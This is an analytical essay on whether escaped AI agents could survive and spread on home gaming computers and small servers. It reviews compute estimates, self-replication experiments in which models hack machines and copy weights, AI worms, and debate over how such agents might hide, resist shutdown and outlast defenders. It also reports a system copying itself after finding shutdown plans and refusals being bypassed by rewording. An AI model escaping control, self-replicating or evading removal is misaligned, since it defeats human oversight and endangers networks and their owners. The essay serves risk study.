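The lag may not stay constant. The best gaming card had 24 gigabytes of memory in 2020, and the RTX 5090 of 2025 has only 32, so most of the improvement has come from making models more capable at the same size. Epoch lists distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's output, as one of the causes. Distillation should keep working as long as better large models appear, but there must be some limit to how much 20 gigabytes can hold, and models may reach it first in factual knowledge.

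A frontier AI also probably could not move onto a gaming card itself. Its weights would not fit, and a drastically cut-down copy would probably lose most of its skill. It could run somebody else's open model, which might not share its aims because it was trained separately, or it could distil a smaller version of itself. Distillation needs a lot of data and a training run. The AI would have to complete that run before it dispersed, or use whatever hardware it could get afterwards. An escaped AI whose own weights survived only in storage might therefore use small open models to do its work in the meantime.

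### Small models and rules based on compute

Many existing and proposed controls on AI depend on how much computation a model uses. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the United States restricts exports of powerful chips. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) argues that dangerous abilities are moving into models too small for such rules to cover, which he defines as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

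Puri, a researcher at RAND, first looked at benchmark scores for more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard. The model size needed to reach an average score of 35% fell about tenfold within a year. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch, but newer models have continued the trend.

He then estimated how much hardware AI would need to carry out real harmful campaigns, such as the automated posts around the Brexit referendum and a business-email fraud that cost millions. He broke each campaign into text, images and audio, measured the computation each piece needs on an older data-centre chip, Nvidia's V100, and varied the assumptions in simulations. Ten V100s, which he says would cost thousands of dollars second-hand, exceeded his upper estimate of the hardware needed for every campaign he studied. The Brexit campaign involved about 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens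 a post, one RTX 4090 running Qwen 3.5 27B could write 100,000 in about 40 hours.

He thinks tighter rules would not solve the problem, because ordinary business and scientific work needs more computation than the campaigns do. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop protein research.

This is good evidence that producing harmful content is cheap, but much weaker evidence that the content would work. Puri admits that models of this size have not been fully shown to be able to carry out the campaigns, and that developers may have tuned them to benchmarks. Other researchers' experiments provide some evidence that the content could work. In one that he cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. But fraud and disinformation fall far short of a threat to humanity. Puri also accepts that limits on computation still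 hold back harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance. Karnofsky's argument describes a danger of that sort, since his AIs win through their huge numbers.

### Byrnes and Carlsmith on what a brain needs

All of this concerns language models, and even small ones need tens of billions of weights. Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will reach superintelligence and expects dangerous AI to come from something else. His *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025) argues that there is a fairly simple method of learning and reasoning that nobody has discovered yet, and that the human brain shows it is possible. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses much the same learning process throughout, yet people use it for rocketry and running companies, which evolution never prepared them for. Once researchers find the method, Byrnes expects a system that seems unimpressive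 to become superhuman with very little further work, perhaps zero to thirty person-years, and to need very little hardware.

How little hardware an AI would need to match a human brain depends on how much computation the brain does. The most thorough estimate is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. His main method counts signals between brain cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between its cells, and each carries on average 0.1 to 1 signals, called spikes, per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. If matching the effect of one spike takes 1 to 100 calculations, the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second.

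Carlsmith checked this against other evidence, such as computer models of the retina and the energy the brain uses. He concluded that 10^15 calculations a second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. An RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10^13 calculations a second.

| Calculations per second | Place in Carlsmith's estimate | RTX 4090 cards per human-level AI |
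|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | bottom of the main range | 0.12, or eight AIs per card |
| 10^15 | more likely than not enough | 12 |
| 10^17 | top of the main range | 1,200 |
| 10^21 | under 10% chance of needing more | 12 million |

Byrnes's claim that one gaming card would probably be enough therefore assumes less computing power than Carlsmith's middle figure. They differ mostly on how much computation each spike represents. Byrnes counts a spike as about one calculation, which would be too low if the chemistry inside brain cells does much of the brain's computing. Neuroscientists disagree about whether it does. If human-level AI took twelve cards, they would have to be in one building to avoid the delays that slow Petals.

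Memory is another problem. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 3,000 of the largest gaming cards. An efficient program might need far less, because it would not have to copy the brain's wiring, but nobody can show this without having the program.

Training would also take more than one home computer if the method learned as people do. Thirty years of experience at 10^15 calculations a second comes to about 10^24 calculations. One RTX 4090 would need nearly 400 years to do them, and a thousand would need under five months. That number of calculations is still only a tenth of the European threshold, so a brain-like AI could escape rules based on compute more completely than the small models that worry Puri.

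Thousands of researchers have looked for better algorithms without finding the one Byrnes expects, so large language models, which keep improving, may become dangerous first. The long search is only weak evidence against such an algorithm, because researchers have overlooked successful methods before. Even if Byrnes is right, data centre owners who had the method could run it on vastly more hardware than a dispersed AI could, but in his scenario a small group might have it first.

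### How many copies home machines could run

Today's small models permit a rough count of a dispersed population:

copies running = gaming computers in use × share with enough memory × share captured × share of the time available.

All four inputs are assumptions. Valve reported 132 million monthly users of its game shop Steam in 2021, which suggests somewhere between 100 and 200 million gaming computers. Cards with 24 gigabytes are the most expensive of each generation, so the low and middle cases assume that 2 or 3% of those computers have one. The high case assumes 10% because it includes 16-gigabyte cards, which run Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B well. The middle case assumes a captured share of 1%, comparable with the reach of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers. The low case assumes 0.1% and the high case 10%.

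| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computers in use | 100 million | 150 million | 200 million |
| Share with enough memory | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| Share captured | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of the time available | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Copies running at once | 500 | 22,500 | 1 million |

The calculation assumes one copy per machine and leaves out Apple computers, many of which can run these models. It also assumes that an expensive gaming PC is as easy to capture as any other computer. This may overstate how many could be captured, because such machines tend to be newer and their owners are likely to notice a card that runs hot all day. A card can work on several tasks at once if its memory allows, which would raise the total output.

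In the middle case, 22,500 copies of Qwen 3.8 27B at 35 tokens per second could attempt about 600,000 tasks a day of the kind Artificial Analysis sets, each taking almost an hour. That would be ample for large-scale fraud. But 22,500 is less than a hundredth of 1% of Karnofsky's 300 million copies, and each copy would be less capable than the human-level workers he has in mind. Even in the high case, the number of copies would be only a third of 1% of his.

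The captured share makes the most difference because it varies a hundredfold between the low and high cases. It is also the input defenders can change fastest. They cannot take graphics cards from their owners, but a security update that closed the hole the AI was using could protect most machines within weeks.

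## The Palisade experiment: models that copy themselves to new machines

The number of home computers an AI could capture depends partly on whether it can install itself on a new machine without human help, an ability AI safety researchers call autonomous replication. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole process, from taking control of a machine to starting a working copy of the model on it. Earlier researchers had tested only parts of this process.

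### Earlier tests

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 32 AI systems, each built on a different language model, to set up a working copy of themselves on a second machine. Each system had ten attempts, and a copy counted only if it ran independently of the original and answered requests. Eleven of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The 10% figure is uncertain, because with one success in ten attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

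The researchers, from Fudan University in Shanghai, stressed that a 14-billion-parameter model can run on a personal computer. This is correct, since the model takes up about 8 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. But every system already had access to the second machine, a simulated computer on the same physical server, so none had to break in.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tested the separate skills involved in replication. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, contains 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting the model up on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. The five leading models tested succeeded on many individual tasks, but in 2025 the researchers judged that none posed a credible threat of replicating.

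AISI has since tracked progress on the same tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at setting up a copy and keeping it running. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that models would probably fail in real conditions. Success rates on separate tasks also overstate the chance of completing the whole process, because a model with a 60% chance at each of four stages would get through all four only 13% of the time.

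These tests measure what models can do when somebody asks them to. In late 2025 AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues did report that a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. The researchers had set up that situation deliberately, so their result is compatible with AISI's.

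### What Palisade measured

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* covers more than 1,000 runs with ten models. Four were Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which had to copy their own weights and the harness, the program that lets a model run commands on a computer. The other six were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These have no access to their own weights, so they had to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, a 122-billion-parameter model that takes up about 119 gigabytes.

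Each run began with one written instruction telling the agent to take control of a named target machine and set up a copy there. Nobody intervened after that. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests, whether or not it could make further copies. Palisade left out runs in which the model refused the task, but the last column of the table counts them as failures.

| Model | Weights copied | Working copies | Success rate | Rate counting refusals |
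|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
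| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when measuring what a model can do. Rewording the instruction often got around them, and anyone with a model's weights can train them away.

The success rate rose quickly, from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, a result Palisade emphasizes, but the two models had different tasks. GPT-5.4 had to install the 119-gigabyte model in a single session, while Qwen copied its own much smaller file and could hand the copying over to a second agent that started afresh.

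Most of the failures came after the agent had taken control of the target. Opus 4.5 gained control in all 37 of its runs but finished only six copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control in 30 runs and finished nine. This matches AISI's finding that models are weakest at the later stages. However, Palisade attributes these late failures mostly to slow file transfers and to agents running out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Better software could probably fix both without a better model.

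### Copies of copies

A population grows only if the copies can make copies. To test this, Palisade saved the machine left by a successful run, started the next round from it, and had the copy attack a new target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts in the first round, 9% in the second (10 of 114) and 6% in the third (6 of 94).

A copied file of weights is identical to the original, so the model does not degrade with each copy. The success rate may have fallen because the later targets were harder, or because the copies set up their software less well than the researchers did. Palisade changed the target and the generation together, so we can't tell from its figures which explanation is right, and the difference between 9% and 6% is small enough to be chance. An agent that made one attempt per round at these rates would get through all three rounds about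 once in 900 tries.

In the best-known result, Qwen3.6-27B completed a longer chain across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Palisade started the model once, in Canada. The model took control of the next machine, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same to the machine after it. The third copy was running in India after 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per copy, when the researchers stopped the experiment. Each machine already had the address of the next one, so the agent never had to look for a target. At the 33% success rate the model achieved in its other runs, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. The chain is therefore good evidence that a model can copy itself repeatedly, but it doesn't show much about how often this would happen.

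### Gaming computers

Palisade concludes, without testing it, that Qwen3.6-27B "runs on consumer-grade hardware", which would make self-copying possible for a dispersed AI. Every Qwen model in the study ran on data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The three smaller models used one A100 and the largest used two H100s. The claim is based on Epoch AI's model-size limit for gaming cards, which assumes 4-bit weights.

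A 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, far more than the 32 gigabytes on an RTX 5090. At 4 bits it takes about 15 gigabytes, so the claim is plausible for a quantized model. But Epoch's limit leaves little room for long contexts, and an agent that spends an hour reading command output accumulates a very long one. If agents ran out of context on 80-gigabyte cards, they would probably do so more often on a gaming card. No one seems to have measured how much quantization hurts performance on this kind of task, where one early mistake can ruin everything after it.

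Moving the weights over home connections would also be slower. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes between cloud machines. A home connection that uploads 2.5 megabytes per second would need about 1 hour 40 minutes to send the 15-gigabyte version and 6 hours to send the 54-gigabyte one. Each new machine could get the file faster by downloading it from a public site, which takes about 20 minutes for the smaller version at 100 megabits per second. Some agents in the study did this without being prompted, most often Opus 4.6, which downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models. This would not work for a stolen frontier model unless somebody published its weights.

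Anthropic has come closer to testing household equipment. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get inference running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. The hardware included Apple computers and a PC with an RTX 4090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. So a model of that size, which takes about 5 gigabytes at 4 bits, can probably handle the installation step on a gaming PC.

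### When copies multiply

Palisade's percentages say little on their own about whether a population would grow. That also depends on how long each copy survives:

new copies per copy = attempts before removal × success rate.

The population grows if the result is above one and shrinks until it dies out if the result is below one, even if some attempts succeed. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infectious diseases. The table gives the number of attempts each copy must exceed for the population to grow at each of Palisade's rates, and how long those attempts would take if made one after another at 30 to 60 minutes each.

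| Success rate | Attempts needed per copy | Time a copy must survive |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | more than 1.2 | about 1 hour |
| 33% | more than 3 | 1.5 to 3 hours |
| 19% | more than 5 | 2.5 to 5 hours |
| 9% | more than 11 | 5.5 to 11 hours |
| 6% | about 17 | 8 to 17 hours |

Surviving this long would not be difficult. Palisade cites a figure from the security company Mandiant that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts, and even a 6% success rate would produce about 14 new copies. It might not last that long if the owner noticed the busy graphics card.

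Early luck matters a lot. A copy that makes six attempts, each with a 19% chance of success, produces an average of 1.14 new copies, so the population should grow in the long run. But a population that starts with one copy has about a 72% chance of dying out, because the first few copies may all fail. Starting with ten copies lowers that chance to about 4%. Removing copies is therefore far more effective in the first hours than later.

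Palisade also built a public simulator that applies its measured rates and times to an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that, with Opus 4.6's figures, the simulator produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit, mainly because the simulator assumes unlimited targets.

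### How many real targets there are

The researchers supplied every target in the experiment, each with a suitable graphics card, a single, simple flaw, and none of the defences that companies normally add. Getting from first access to full control was also easier than usual. On the real internet, a copy would have to find such machines itself, which the experiment did not test. Palisade notes that few servers open to the internet have large enough cards, and thinks that finding ones that are also vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle.

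If only one in a hundred of the machines a copy tried were suitable, the 19% success rate would fall to 0.19%, and each copy would need more than 500 attempts on average to produce another. The time needed would not rise a hundredfold, because a copy could quickly reject machines without a graphics card. The population would still stop growing once it had used up the suitable machines. Home computers with gaming cards are far more numerous than suitable servers, but most sit behind routers that block connections from strangers, and Palisade's method of spreading was designed for servers.

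Security specialists have focused on how artificial the targets were. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In the Hungarian news report *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le és többszörözi* (Qubit, 2026), independent expert Michał Woźniak calls the study very interesting but sees no realistic danger yet for secure company networks or banks.

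O'Reilly also argues that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every captured machine would be impossible to miss. This objection is strong for an ordinary office but weaker for businesses that run AI models, where transfers of that size are routine. It is weaker still for homes, where nobody monitors the network and a single video game can be 100 gigabytes. A 15-gigabyte model would be less conspicuous in any of these places.

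### Follow-up work

A month after Palisade's study, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a self-copying agent for much longer in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another, around an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics card. They released it fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines with common weaknesses. On average, it took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or about one copy every eight hours. The longest line of copies ran to seven generations.

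Their worm got round the shortage of graphics cards by running the model only on captured machines with a suitable card. The other machines ran only the harness and sent their requests to a machine with the model. This lets a small number of cards support a much larger network, but most of the machines were not complete copies and could do nothing if they lost contact with a machine that had the model.

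The worm also exploited three security flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them. Defenders usually stop a worm by fixing the flaws it relies on, but this one could switch to others. Updates would still help, though a single one might not stop it. Guan and colleagues did not test the worm against active defence. Nobody removed copies during the runs, so the growth condition was not tested, and the researchers left out any ability to hide.

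Zhou and Freeman tried the full copying process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was installing Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, because the imitation devices were too small for GLM-5.2, which ran on a separate server. The devices had an open connection that required no password, so the researchers call the result an upper bound. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). He is right about self-replication, as no model in that test copied its own weights.

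No other open-weight model that Zhou and Freeman tested completed the process, and they found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer still make mistakes when carrying out the steps in sequence. This seems inconsistent with Palisade's 33% success rate for a 27-billion-parameter model. The difference is most likely due to the set-up, since Palisade named the target and split the work between two agents. Success rates for small models seem to depend heavily on how much the surrounding software helps.

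They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate, but call this a rough estimate. The estimate relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Palisade's results give some reason to doubt that general ability is a good predictor of whether a model can copy itself. GPT-5 scores higher on the index than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but made no copies in 47 runs, while the Qwen model made four in 31, though its set-up was easier.

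Zhou and Freeman also ran a 26-billion-parameter model split across 15 cheap Android television boxes, at 0.39 tokens per second. It would need between 71 and 150 hours to set itself up on a new device, and the 9-billion-parameter model would need between 28 and 51. If the number of infected devices doubled every 28 hours, it would reach two million in about 24 days. At 150 hours per doubling it would take a little over four months, which would give defenders much more time. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 years of work, but this overstates the obstacle because the copies would share the work.

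Kimwolf, a real network of infected devices, reached roughly two million devices at its peak. At 15 boxes per copy, a network that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Zhou and Freeman put the copies' combined output at about that of 40 H100 cards. Barnett's lower figure for training a single frontier model is 10,000 GPUs.

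## The 2024 dispute over whether escaped agents could keep up with AI companies

A population of AI copies could grow for months and still matter very little if the AI companies improved faster than the copies did. Researchers argued about this on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing AI safety. The argument began in May 2024 with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024), who was then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. Segerie called escaped agents one of the main reasons he worries about AI.

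An agent capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems in the wild. An earlier post, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, proposed this ability as a threshold for danger. ARA is broader than the self-copying that Palisade measured, and the dispute was mostly about the ability to adapt.

### Segerie's argument

Segerie first argues that an agent can pay for itself and rent more GPUs for its copies if it reliably earns more than its own GPU costs. If a GPU rented for $1 an hour, and every copy earned $1.10 an hour and spent all of it on rent, the population would grow by 10% an hour and double about every seven hours. The copies would run out of customers within days at that rate, and Segerie himself expects their numbers to level off. He compares the result to an endemic virus, always present somewhere and hard to get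 rid of.

Segerie thinks the harm would depend on how well the agents adapt. The early ones might be dumb enough to stop. But once an agent could also hide and resist shutdown, he thinks the world would have passed a point of no return. Anyone could download published weights and start it again, copies could lie dormant on home computers, and shutting down the internet would eventually starve the cities that depend on it for supplies. The agent could spread again from a single surviving copy. Segerie puts the chance that such agents would set off an irreversible, gradual loss of human control at about 60%. He did not expect the first of them to kill everyone, and he guessed that they might be six months or five years away.

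His argument relies on natural selection. Copies that are better at surviving leave more copies, so later generations would be more capable and more inclined to preserve themselves, whatever the original's goals were.

This is the weakest step, because selection needs differences that copies can pass on, and copies of a weights file are identical. The agents would have to retrain themselves, alter their own software or switch to other weights before selection could favor some over others. In the discussion under his post, Segerie accepted that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. He expected much of the improvement to come from the open-source community, which keeps finding ways to compress models and run them on scattered machines. That is more plausible, but the agents' progress would then depend on what other people publish.

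### The compute penalty

The main reply came from Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, who thought that escaped agents were "just not a very compelling threat model". He argued that they would live on the fringes of society and spend their time evading people trying to shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with far fewer computers. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would have to fool the police and everyone else who looks into large sums. Ngo's argument is about systems of roughly human ability or a little above it, as he thought superintelligent agents could do all of this.

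The shortage of computers translates into a delay. Suppose that the agents learn of every improvement in AI methods for free and lack only computing power. Then

delay in years = log(company's computing power ÷ agents' computing power) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain),

where the efficiency gain is the yearly factor of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites.

| Company's advantage in computing power | Delay if efficiency gains 3× a year | Delay if efficiency gains 60× a year |
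|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 50 times | 3.6 years | 11 months |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |

The middle estimate was that a dispersed AI could capture 22,500 gaming cards. If all of them were RTX 4090s, they would do about as many calculations per second as 1,900 H100s, about a fiftieth of the 100,000 GPUs at the top of Barnett's range for training one frontier model. That would put the agents one to four years behind AI companies. The real delay would be longer, because home computers can't combine their computing power nearly as well as chips in one building, and the largest companies have more than one such cluster.

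Like the lag of home-sized models, this delay is a lasting handicap only if the capability needed to be dangerous rises as the companies' AI improves, which Ngo's phrase "stay relevant" assumes. Segerie answered that the agents need not improve as fast as the companies, and that the real question was how long they would take to become frightening.

Other commenters thought the agents could avoid the penalty by stealing computing power. One suggested that agents good enough at hacking to take over most of the internet might end up with more computing power than the companies. This is unconvincing, since most machines on the internet can't run a capable model. When the argument resumed in 2026, a defender of Ngo's position added that the chips that can run one are valuable, so their owners tend to notice when somebody else is using them.

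An escaped agent would do better to steal a company's finished model than to train its own, because the delay in the table would not apply. It would still need hardware that could run the model, and it would have to steal each new generation. If the companies' security improves along with their models, each theft will be harder than the last.

A commenter also used Segerie's figure of a dollar an hour to make an economic objection. The commenter argued that companies will run profitable agents long before any agent escapes, and that their competition would push the price of AI services down towards the cost of the computing power. An agent that earns $1.10 an hour today would then earn barely a dollar, so an escaped agent that paid for its computing could neither save nor grow. The objection works well against such an agent, but not against one on captured home computers, which would pay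 no rent and make a profit at any price.

### Keeping up with defenders

The 2026 argument also included a point missing in 2024. A worm only has to beat the defences of the machines it attacks, and doesn't compete with AI companies for customers or research results. One participant, who had written about self-copying worms, compared it to a biological virus, which is dangerous despite being good only at infecting and spreading.

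The reply was that defences will improve too. Companies can use frontier models to find and fix flaws in ordinary software, and a machine that has withstood repeated attacks by a frontier model should be safe from a weaker one. This narrows Ngo's race to one between the agents and their targets' defences.

This reply is weak because most machines never get that treatment. A participant who works in computer security estimated that at least two out of three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled criminal group for more than a few weeks. He admitted that his sample was biased, because customers often call him when somebody is already breaking in. Even so, many of the weaknesses he sees are old, unfixed ones that simple scripts can find. Home computers mostly update themselves, which helps, but nobody is paid to look after them.

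### Size and detection

Ngo's other main argument was that agents become easier to find as they grow. A group that spends millions of dollars on computing power is in effect a large criminal organisation, which states have many ways to detect and suppress. He thought it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes for money but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computers. A commenter disagreed with the second point, arguing that the world's GPUs are so scattered and loosely tracked that it would be very hard to block agents from using any of them.

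One commenter gave only about a 60% chance that humanity would respond by hunting down every autonomous AI. The commenter knew of no law in any country that forbids an autonomous AI to exist, so long as it obeys other laws. Removing every autonomous AI would require either agreement among dozens of countries or hacking operations on foreign soil. If the agents behaved like small companies and hurt nobody, many people would ask for evidence that they were dangerous.

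That is a good reason to doubt that people would react early, but a weaker reason to worry, because the agents that provoke no reaction are doing no visible harm. An agent that stays quiet until it is strong would be more worrying. Segerie hoped for a convincing warning before that point but was unsure that one would come. In 2026 another participant doubted that small-scale harm from escaped agents would serve as a warning at all, and expected people to get used to it, much as they have to spam and ransomware.

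### Removing every group

The most careful defence of the worry in 2024 came from a commenter who made a smaller claim than Segerie's. The commenter argued that AIs of about human level, in a world much like today's, might be difficult to shut down completely even if governments made a concerted effort. The agents would work in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, each with its own hardware and security habits, so discovering one would not lead investigators to the rest. Insurgencies and hacker networks have proved very hard to eliminate completely, even when states spent heavily on the effort.

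The commenter also said that the agents would not get 5% of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company, and that their position would probably get worse as governments and manufacturers tracked new chips more carefully. The commenter added that surviving would not by itself let the agents take over or cause significant damage, and did not think people should focus on scenarios in which fairly dumb agents cause a disaster by copying themselves.

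How many groups there are matters a great deal, if they really are separate:

chance that at least one group survives = 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ,

where N is the number of groups and s is each group's chance of surviving the search. If investigators find each of 100 groups with 95% probability, the chance that at least one escapes is still 99.4%. They would have to find each group with 99% probability to bring it down to 63%, and with 99.9% to bring it below 10%.

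But the formula assumes that the groups fail independently, which is unlikely if they run copies of one model. Because the copies have the same weights, they will tend to solve problems in the same way, including how to hide. An investigator who works out how one group hides its traffic may have found the method that most groups use. Human insurgents differ from one another far more than copies of a model do. The agents could try to make themselves different, and the commenter's claim depends on their succeeding.

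Current agents don't look well suited to staying hidden. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report*, from a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems act on their own, found that agents performed significantly worse on challenges that called for strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries. The same agents could rebuild complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks. So the skills that make an agent useful to its owner are well ahead of the ones that would keep it hidden. This gap may not last, and a dormant agent needs less stealth than an active one.

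### Survivors and a slowdown

The best argument in the discussion for worrying about escaped agents, even if they can't catch up or do much damage, came from a commenter who agreed with Ngo that they are not very frightening in themselves. The commenter worried that if the risks became obvious and the world wanted to slow AI development, escaped agents would continue it after companies stopped. The agents would also be harder to track, because they supply their own labour while companies need human employees. The commenter guessed that powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work, which would reduce an even chance of success to about 40%.

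Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle the escaped agents. He compared them with North Korea's weapons programme during an imagined race between the United States and China to build something worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea would fall further behind, and if there were enough political will to end the race, China could also press North Korea to stop. The commenter agreed that throttling would reduce the risk, but thought cutting the agents off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the companies down.

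I think neither side won this exchange outright, but the North Korean example is an odd one for Ngo to choose.

It shows a smaller programme falling behind, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through decades of sanctions, including some that China voted for.

Under the delay formula, if the companies paused, agents with a thousandth of their computing power would take 1.7 to 6.3 years to reach the level at which the companies stopped, assuming AI methods kept improving at their present pace. Throttling the agents' computing power by another factor of ten would add between seven months and two years. The agents would therefore probably not catch up during a two-year pause, but they would during a twenty-year pause unless somebody removed them first.

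These figures probably overstate the agents' strength. Companies do much of the research that makes AI more efficient, so a pause that covered research would slow the agents as well. Universities and hobbyists would continue to publish their work, and the agents could do some research of their own, though this would leave them fewer computers for other tasks.

Segerie agreed with Ngo that phrases in his own post such as "without a treaty, we are screwed" were too strong, but still claimed that agents of this kind might be very hard to stop once they were loose. His collaborator Épiphanie Gédéon said the dispute depended on two unknowns: whether an escaped agent's abilities level off or grow exponentially, and how long a takeover would take after its release. Gédéon could imagine many scenarios in which the agents stagnate. The remaining worry was that people could do little after a release,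 whereas a pause might still come in time if the companies came close to superintelligence with no agents at large.

### Small servers as a refuge

Ngo and his critics said little about where the agents would physically be. Daniel Kokotajlo made a relevant rough calculation. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, the scenario from which the *Rogue Replication Timeline* branches off. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain builds Agent-2, a model that could survive and copy itself if it escaped. A reader objected that such an expensive model could run on only a few servers, whose administrators would surely notice it.

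Kokotajlo replied that Agent-2 certainly couldn't run on personal computers, but that the number of suitable servers was probably large. OpenBrain has about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run something like a million copies at once. So

share needed per copy = 15% ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000015,

or roughly one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips. If the world had 50 million chips of the H100 class, one copy would need seven or eight of them, which is a single ordinary server. He thought that the candidates probably included some academic clusters and hobby projects.

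The calculation divides up computing power but leaves out memory. A million copies in a data centre share their weights, since one loaded set can serve many tasks at once, but a copy running alone needs a complete set. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter supposed that a frontier model might take 5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight, which would fill eight to twelve servers with eight H100s each. On that assumption, an escaped model would need at least 64 to 96 chips, about ten times Kokotajlo's figure, although those chips could run many copies at once.

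If 1% of the 50 million chips were in clusters of about 100, there would be 5,000 such clusters worldwide. An inspector could in principle visit all of them, but nobody could visit all 150 million gaming computers. An escaped frontier model could run well on the clusters, which are few enough to list, or hide on home computers, which are too numerous to list but would slow it to a token every several seconds. This tradeoff doesn't apply to small models, because they run well on home computers.

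### Harm from inside the data centre

Ngo had another reason for ranking escaped agents low. While they struggled to survive, he wrote, people would be deliberately running millions of other AIs, some of them misaligned, on very sensitive work such as improving AI itself. These AIs would have fast hardware, real permissions and no need to hide. He also thought people had misunderstood why researchers test for replication. Replication began as an easily measured benchmark that roughly tracks more serious dangers, and people came to treat it as the danger itself.

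His critics largely agreed with him about the benchmark but thought it was useful. One argued that if an AI clearly lacks the skill to avoid being shut down, this is fairly strong evidence that it can't be a threat after escaping. Another replied that the same AI could still do serious harm through the access its own company had given it, perhaps with very few controls, and the first commenter accepted the correction.

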